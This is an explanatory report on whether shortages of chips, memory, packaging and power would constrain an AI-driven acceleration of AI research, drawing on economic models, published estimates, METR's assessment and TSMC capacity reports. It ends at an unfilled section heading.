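# Safety research and policy when chips, factories and energy limit the speed of AI takeoff

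## How AI progress depends on computing hardware

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Developers train a network by running it on text, code and practice problems and adjusting these numbers until its answers improve. Training takes months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Developers also need chips to run the trained system for users and to test new ideas in smaller trial runs. The computing power used for all of this is called compute. A company has a fixed amount of compute at any moment, so the chips it uses to serve customers are unavailable for experiments.

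AI also improves through algorithmic progress, which is the discovery of methods that reach the same ability with fewer arithmetic operations. Researchers often combine hardware and algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A developer that triples its chips and finds a method needing a third of the operations has nine times the effective compute. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, cites an estimate by the institute Epoch AI that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. That rate gives a thousandfold increase in three years, which the paper equates with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two successive language models from the company OpenAI.

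The usual distinction is between hardware and software advances. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) count anything that raises the quality or quantity of compute as a hardware advance. Software advances include improvements in data, algorithms, code and even the way a company manages its research.

### Why AI research might speed itself up

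Takeoff is the period, whether short or long, in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself.

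The modern version of the argument starts from the fact that most AI research is done on computers. A system that can write the code, run the experiments and read the results can join the research workforce, and a developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as current ones. Such companies now employ thousands. The larger workforce then finds ways to make AI more capable or cheaper to run, which enlarges the workforce again. Chan and colleagues calculate that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

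Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers describe this balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly how many times the effective research workforce doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. In the simplest model, each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time, so progress accelerates for as long as r stays at that level.

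Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI, from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half, but those conditions may well not hold. Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, progress would soon slow down, and at the high end it would accelerate sharply. All these estimates also come from a period when humans did the research.

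The parameter r accounts only for new ideas becoming harder to find. Research also needs compute for experiments and data for training, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take time. Any of these could become a bottleneck, meaning an input so scarce that adding more of the others yields little. Researchers disagree about whether compute is a bottleneck, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

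### Three feedback loops

AI could contribute to its own improvement through more than software. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, each with its own generation time. A loop's generation time is how long it takes to get from an improved AI system to the next one it helps to build.

| Feedback loop | What AI takes over | Main delay today | Explosion it makes possible | Chance that progress accelerates |
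|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering inside AI developers | About 3 months to train a new leading model | Software explosion (this loop alone) | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a fresh stock of chips | AI-technology explosion (software and chip technology) | About 75% |
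| Chip production | Building and running chip factories with robots, mining included | Years to build a factory | Full-stack explosion (all three loops) | About 90% |

The percentages are the judgement of Davidson and colleagues in March 2025. They apply after full automation and leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war. They rise down the table because the loops add to one another. For example, chip research adds to whatever progress software research is still making. The case for the chip technology loop is based on the history of the semiconductor industry, where each doubling of research inputs produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. The case for the chip production loop is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve the design at all, output more than doubles.

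The paper predicts that AI will take over the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies have unmatched records of their own work. Much knowledge of chipmaking passes from master to apprentice inside firms that are not AI companies, and testing a new process requires physical experiments. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI to advance.

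The delays vary more than a table suggests. A developer can test some improvements to an already trained model within a day. An existing factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but matching the number of chips already in the world takes about a year, if the recent doubling of Nvidia's AI chip revenue every twelve months is a fair proxy. A better lithography machine takes even longer to have an effect, because someone must first build and install it. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten these delays as it improves, so today's figures describe the start of a takeoff better than its later stages.

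The loops also differ in how far they could run before reaching physical limits. The same paper estimates that software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), chip technology by another 6, and chip production on Earth by 5 more. These are rough guesses, but they imply that software improvements alone could carry a takeoff a long way if nothing stopped them. Hardware supply therefore matters most because it might slow the software loop.

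### From lithography machine to power supply

The American company Nvidia dominates the design of AI processors, although Google and others design their own. To manufacture a chip, lithography machines project the pattern of its circuit onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Chip factories, known as fabs, use lithography machines to build up circuits layer by layer on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each yield many chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, including Nvidia's, with Samsung and Intel well behind.

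An AI processor is of little use unless data reaches it fast enough, so it needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. The processor and memory are then joined on a shared base with very dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging, in which TSMC also leads. The finished units go into servers, which are housed in data centres with their own networks and cooling. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own much of the world's data-centre capacity. Data centres draw electricity from local grids or their own generators, and no single firm dominates the supply. Large gas turbines come mostly from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

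No stage can substitute for another. Extra processors don't help a company that lacks memory, and finished servers can't be used for research until someone connects them to power. The scarcest stage therefore limits how much computing power is available, and which stage is scarcest can change from year to year. The chain also gives companies and countries that don't train AI influence over it. Davidson and colleagues note that a software explosion could happen on chips already in the United States, while one that needs better chips would depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

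### What a hardware-constrained takeoff is

A hardware-constrained takeoff is one whose pace depends on how fast companies can add chips, data centres and power, rather than on how fast anyone finds new ideas. AI must already be doing enough research to speed up progress if compute were plentiful. Compute must also be scarce enough that 10% more of it would noticeably change the pace, while 10% more research talent, human or artificial, would change it very little.

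AI progress can be fast even when hardware limits it. Doubling the stock of chips every year is already fast by the standards of any other industry, and better chip technology could make it faster. Hardware may also limit progress for only part of the takeoff. Davidson and colleagues sketch a "gradual" scenario, in which progress starts slowly and speeds up later, and a "bumpy" one, in which a limited early surge comes before the larger acceleration. In both, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and an expansion of industry. They note that these scenarios have received little strategic thought compared with a rapid software explosion.

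A shortage of data can be mistaken for a shortage of hardware. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This takes compute, so in those fields a data shortage partly becomes a hardware shortage. In biology, the missing data may have to come from slow laboratory experiments, and more chips would not supply it. A takeoff waiting on those experiments is constrained by data, even if chips are also scarce.

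Regulation or a company's own decision to wait can also slow a takeoff, even when chips are available. According to the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models (how well their behaviour fits what their developers intend). It also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Whoever imposes such a delay can lift it quickly, but nobody can end a shortage of factories simply by deciding to.

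Ordinary slow progress could look just like a hardware-constrained takeoff on a graph. If AI turned out to be poor at research, or if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them, capabilities might still climb steadily as companies bought more chips. But only in a hardware-constrained takeoff would companies have a backlog of promising experiments, devised by AI, that they lacked the chips to run. A sudden increase in chip supply would then set off a surge in capabilities, while under ordinary slow progress the steady climb would continue.

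### How much AI research AI does in late 2026

The first of the two conditions, that AI does enough research to matter, is no longer hypothetical, though the figures collected by Chan and colleagues come almost entirely from AI developers. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research and development work AI completes on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google say AI is part of nearly all their technical work but give no comparable figure. Code is easy to count, but the share written by AI doesn't measure how much AI contributes to progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

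The closest thing to an outside check is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on internal data, surveys and about 15 interviews. The central result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found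 most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

People disagree about what the same evidence shows. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a document from the day before, in which the company judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish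 summarises METR's view as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace could well quicken further.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. But Anthropic's training compute could have kept growing at its old rate, so the finding does not show that the company could have managed without new chips. METR also reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimate, on average, that they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while measured progress has only about doubled. Some of that gap is surely because employees overestimate their productivity, and some is because the best model is newer than most of the period METR measured. The rest may come from work that more productive employees cannot speed up, such as waiting for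 chips to run an experiment.

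## Whether scarce compute can hold back AI that does AI research

Suppose a developer had a million capable AI researchers but no more chips than before. The argument that its progress would stall has three premises. The first is that AI research needs both thinking and experiments, because nobody can reliably tell which ideas will improve a large model without trying them. The second is that thinking and experiments are complements, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. The third is that automation multiplies only the thinking, since experiments still have to run on chips. If all three premises hold, the developer will soon have far more ideas than it can test.

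An optimist might answer that research would at least settle at a new, much faster pace. The sceptic replies that ideas get harder to find. Each advance takes more experiments than the last, so on fixed hardware even fast progress slows once AI is learning as much as it can from each experiment. This exchange comes from Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which sets out the sceptic's case before arguing against it.

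Few people deny that AI research needs some experiments. The dispute is over how far thinking can replace them, and whether better software lets them run on so little compute that fixed hardware no longer holds research back.

### A formula for the ceiling

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

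As Davidson uses the formula, Y is the pace of software progress compared with today's, K is the compute available for research, and L is the amount of thinking, human and artificial. K and L both equal 1 today, so Y does too. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at the starting point, where 1% more compute raises the pace by α%. ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. When ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), the Cobb–Douglas function.

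If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, Y has a ceiling when ρ is negative, because L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the second term vanishes. The ceiling is α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, it is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so an endless supply of perfect AI researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as today. With ρ = −0.1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−10), or about 1,000 times today's pace. When ρ is 0 or above, the term with L never vanishes and there is no ceiling.

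| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

In the column for ten times the thinking, the pace differs by only about a third between ρ = −0.4 and ρ = 0. This makes it hard to tell from current events whether scarce compute will hold back AI research. A developer could get a substantial early speed-up from AI and still be close to a low ceiling.

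The ceiling also depends heavily on α, which gets much less attention than ρ. Davidson sets α at 0.5. If companies spend their research money sensibly, α should roughly equal compute's share of that spending, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put between 59% and 75% at OpenAI. Raising α from 0.5 to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ = −0.4, and from about 1,000 to 58 when ρ = −0.1.

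### Epoch's case and Davidson's reply

Epoch AI made the bottleneck argument in a post that Davidson quotes. Epoch conceded that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, but complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy, and it saw no reason to treat AI research as an exception. It cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that a software-driven acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson isn't sure how Epoch reached that figure. He suggests it reasoned that the pace of progress could never exceed about six times today's, and would then slow as ideas became harder to find. He has been told that other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2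 and 100 times today's pace.

Most of Davidson's reply concerns extrapolating from factories to AI companies. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold. Automated research would change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Estimates also move closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that use whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise in a similar way within days or weeks. He may be right about the speed, but he assumes that a good way of doing research with little compute exists.

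The estimates borrowed from factory studies count workers but ignore their ability. AIs doing research would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but ability clearly matters in research.

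Davidson gives more weight to what researchers could do with unlimited time to think. They could run smaller experiments, abandon failing ones early, design better ones and optimise every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory has much less room for improvement. He therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He derives this range from an intuition about the ceiling, and grants that a sceptic could just accept a low one. The derivation also assumes that α, the weight on compute, is 0.5. If it is two-thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires ρ to be about −0.12, so the same intuition would imply that the inputs replace each other more easily than he claims.

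His top-ranked argument is that scarce compute would stop progress only if it limited every route to better AI. One that escapes the limit might be small experiments, better tools built around existing models, or models that generate their own training data.

Despite these objections, in 2025 he put the chance of a software-driven explosion at 10% to 40%, so even the best-known critic of the bottleneck argument thought it less likely than not. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He adds that he may not disagree with Epoch's overall conclusion, but he differs on timing. He expects compute to matter little early on and possibly a great deal after several orders of magnitude of progress.

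### The abacus test

One objection to low values of ρ, raised in discussion of Davidson's argument, uses the example of an AI company with today's staff whose only computer is a man with an abacus. Suppose this company is the starting point, with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights. Because the formula treats its two inputs alike, it implies that unlimited hardware could speed up the company's research by at most 5.7 times. That is absurd, because replacing the abacus with a data centre would make modern AI research possible.

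The abacus example is less damaging than it looks. Equal weights mean that extra compute and extra thinking are equally useful at the start, but in the abacus company another researcher would be almost worthless. If compute instead has a weight of 0.999, the same formula lets hardware speed up research by about 30 million times. Davidson answered along these lines, arguing that top researchers at real AI companies earn enormous salaries and researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input can be close to worthless. The example does show the danger of borrowing a value of ρ and guessing α, which is a weakness of both Davidson's ceilings and the one he derives from Epoch's number.

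Epoch's position is harder to reconcile with history. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the current era of AI, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour at the leading edge grew by three or four. If ρ were −0.4, compute would have become 40 to 100 times less important relative to labour over that period, and companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, which they plainly haven't. Davidson accepts that this counts against the simple formula, and he moved his own estimate of ρ closer to zero as a result.

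A sceptic can avoid this objection by redefining K as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. Perhaps an experiment teaches researchers about leading models only if it uses at least, say, 1% of the compute that goes into training one. Training runs have grown enormously, so the number of such experiments has not risen by eight orders of magnitude, and Davidson thinks it has fallen. On this view, companies buy ever more chips to keep the number of useful experiments from collapsing, which fits their spending.

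Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed as they became scarcer, and it didn't. This is a good argument against the most extreme view, that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. It is weaker against a moderate view, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time and may have offset the scarcity of experiments.

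Whether better software loosens the compute bottleneck also depends on how close to the frontier researchers must test. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same hardware. If those experiments remain informative, automating research increases the number of useful experiments as well as the amount of thinking, contrary to the premise that it increases only the thinking. But if researchers must always test near the frontier, and the frontier moves up with each gain in efficiency, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

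### What four companies' spending reveals

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure σ in AI research itself. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Three of the four were founded after 2014, so there are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu assume that a company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the amount of research it wants. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company shifts its mix towards compute, and σ can be estimated from the size of that shift. Over the decade, the price of a computation fell steeply relative to wages. Companies responded by using so much more compute per employee that wages became a smaller part of their costs, which implies that the two inputs are substitutes. Whitfill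 and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, and at that value scarce compute puts no ceiling on research.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of frontier experiments a company could run. They define this number as the company's research compute divided by the compute used to train its models, multiplied by a constant that reflects how small an experiment can be and still be informative. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative, the constant is 1,000. This version makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the constant stays fixed, so AI never gets better than people at learning from small tests. The second is that better algorithms never increase the number of experiments, because they reduce the compute needed for research and frontier training in the same proportion.

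Measured this way, experiments became more expensive faster than wages rose, since models grew faster than computation got cheaper. Wages still became a smaller share of costs, as happens when buyers can't replace the input that is getting more expensive. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

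So the same 27 observations imply either no ceiling or the lowest possible one, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer. The answer changed drastically, which is some evidence for the frontier version, though the same thing might happen if both versions were wrong.

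The data are weak evidence for either side. No company publishes its research compute year by year. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments stays constant, although the dispute is about whether those experiments are scarce. The ratio itself is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may rest on different accounting, but research used less compute than training according to the first and more according to the second.

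Other data are also rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The paper describes its robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but in one of them, calculating compute prices differently cuts the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below 1 means that labor and compute are complements, so limited compute would again cap research progress.

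### The returns to research once compute counts

A ceiling is not the only way for scarce compute to prevent an explosion. Progress can also slow down with no ceiling at all, and that depends on r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues derive r from a simple equation for software quality, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software improves. E is research effort, λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort adds to the rate of discovery, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. After full automation, doubling software efficiency, A, supports twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1.

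Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 cover computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues' figure of a tenfold pace within a year and a half comes from adding up the lengths of nine such doublings, the first lasting 4.5 months. But the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.2. In the other two fields it reaches down to 0.73 and 0.38.

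Those estimates measure research effort from publication records, and the equation has no separate term for compute. Ho and Whitfill show what happens if effort is a Cobb–Douglas mix with a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour. Automation increases only the labour, so the relevant number is a third of r. The estimates of 1.2 and 1.9 become 0.4 and 0.6. Both are below 1, so progress slows down. Only the very top of the range for language models stays just above 1.

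This correction assumes ρ = 0, the value at which the formula has no ceiling. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and by Davidson's account its calculation used the same value. He considers the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion at that value. The argument over ρ, which takes up most of this debate, therefore can't explain why Forethought's calculation supports acceleration and Ho and Whitfill's correction doesn't. The difference must come from the size of r and the share of research that depends on compute.

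Neither is well known. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, using its staff, compute spending and the estimated improvement in training efficiency. They got about 0.96 even before the correction. But the calculation leaves out academic research, which OpenAI draws on and which has probably grown more slowly than the company. Including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r.

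Chan and colleagues give further reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. The historical data come from years of rapid compute growth, so some gains credited to better ideas may have depended on more compute. In that case, r would be lower on fixed hardware. Estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. They also count researchers without adjusting for ability, although one brilliant researcher may achieve what many mediocre ones never would.

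Chan and colleagues read Whitfill and Wu as showing that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It is unclear whether they must, because researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions. Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion and that existing evidence doesn't rule it out. This conclusion is fair but weak, since the evidence rules out very little.

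### Better algorithms that need bigger machines

Compute may also limit what a company can do with a discovery. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has favoured large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. They illustrate an extreme case with C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms raise capability no further unless training compute also grows.

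If compute is scarce, AI systems that do AI research might learn how to build a much better system but lack the hardware to train it. Their discoveries would accumulate and take effect only when more hardware arrived.

The paper offers the counterargument that companies may have found algorithms suited to large machines because they knew large machines were coming. A company with fixed hardware would have good reason to look for methods that make the most of small training runs, as university groups already do. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what AI could discover under a shortage. This objection applies to all the historical estimates and is probably the best reason not to treat a compute bottleneck as established.

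### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would speed up even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They don't try to settle what research would look like after full automation. The group is mostly economists and includes Whitfill and Wu.

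Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs
- the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the increase in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each grew about threefold a year in their data, so the return to research is about 1. The link from algorithms to capability is about 6.5. The condition then holds if one extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

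The paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the older model found no clear gain in engineering productivity. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The paper argues that even this is probably too high, because people overestimate such gains and because labour is only part of research. By this estimate, AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

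The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The same paper lists another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the fourfold gain would already exceed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this growth, which the calculation omits, would instead raise the threshold, because research inputs would be growing faster and the return to research would be lower. It also means that these models are taking a growing share of the chips that experiments need.

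The gain per point is unlikely to stay the same either. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and the authors expect the effect to keep growing. The gain from the latest few points could also be much higher than the average over all 16.

Evidence from one narrow task suggests that adding AI labour does not always produce much more progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. If this holds more widely, progress is currently limited partly by the quality of AI's ideas, and extra chips would help less than the bottleneck argument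 assumes. But better models could change that within a few releases.

In a note published by METR, Whitfill and the paper's lead author, Tom Cunningham, warn that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but admit that it is expensive, and suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour in place of human labour. A survey would be cheaper still. It would ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

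The survey could detect the extreme case in which thinking and experiments are perfect complements, because doubling the researchers would then add nothing. But it could not settle the dispute between Epoch and Davidson. With equal weights, twice as much thinking raises the pace by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and by 41% at ρ = 0, and no manager can judge a difference that small. With a hundred times as much thinking on the same compute, the formula gives about four times the pace at ρ = −0.4 and ten times at ρ = 0. A company can run a hundred times as many AI agents for an experiment but cannot hire a hundred times as many people, so the version with AI labour is more informative as well as cheaper.

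To test whether small experiments are good enough, Ho and Whitfill suggest collecting improvements found in small training runs and checking how many still work in much larger ones. If most do, Whitfill and Wu's estimate from raw compute becomes the better guide, and a software-driven explosion looks more likely. If most fail, the frontier version gains support. Checking an idea at full scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run the final stage of the test.

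Companies could supply some of the missing evidence without running new experiments. They know how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, and how much compute they used to train each model. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish these figures. The spending shares would replace the guesses behind α and show whether experiments or AI labour are taking a growing part of research compute. The training figures would show how fast algorithms have improved since 2024. Based on the paper's numbers, that is enough to determine whether AI progress has already begun to sustain its own acceleration.

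## Which physical limits bind, and how long they take to lift

Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow automated AI research, but there is less doubt that a shortage exists. In late 2026 the makers of advanced chips, memory and packaging all report more demand than they can meet, and some data centre operators are struggling to get power.

A limit binds if easing it alone would produce more usable compute. Suppose that in one year the world can make enough processors for 12 million AI chips and enough memory for 10 million, can package 9 million, and can power 11 million. Packaging is the binding limit, so AI companies get 9 million chips. If packaging capacity then grows by 30%, output rises by only 11%, to 10 million, because memory becomes the binding limit.

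According to Xataka's *Apple encuentra en los 2 nm una salida a sus problemas*, TSMC's most advanced production lines had been limiting Apple's supply of processors. That shortage has eased this year, and Apple now blames a lack of memory chips for the limits on its Mac and iPad production.

Several suppliers can report shortages at once even if only one is limiting production. Customers order each part for the number of systems they want, so every supplier sees orders it can't fill. Some of those orders are also too optimistic. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said he believed every customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". A long order book is therefore weaker evidence of a binding limit than a customer with finished parts waiting for a missing one.

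### Leading-edge chips

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length, such as 5nm, 3nm or 2nm, with smaller numbers for newer generations. *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (TechNode, 2026) put TSMC's 3nm capacity in the second quarter at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, which still fell short of demand. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 2nm capacity was also short and that Nvidia and Apple still dominated the supply. An analyst on the July call said investors assumed that demand for 3nm and newer chips was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked if the real gap was much larger. Wei said only that it was "very big".

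The time needed to add capacity depends on where it comes from. TSMC can convert 5nm machines to 3nm production inside existing buildings. A new fab takes two to three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. A new process generation takes five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production. TSMC sometimes builds a fab in less than two years, presumably when it already knows the process well and has a large site nearby. In October it approved another 3nm fab in Tainan that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*.

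TSMC has the most power to shorten the wait, but it also bears the loss if it builds too much. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. In July its finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. Those plans already allow for what toolmakers can deliver, but the remark suggests that financial caution also limits how fast TSMC grows. Customers could ease that limit by sharing the risk of overbuilding.

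Other companies can't help as quickly. An analyst on the July call said ASML had just announced more capacity for extreme-ultraviolet machines, but only for 2028. Wei argued that a customer needs about five years to move to another chipmaker, though he has an interest in discouraging customers from switching. According to 张 in *台积电法说会*, TSMC is also discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk is planning, on condition that TSMC operates it.

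### High-bandwidth memory

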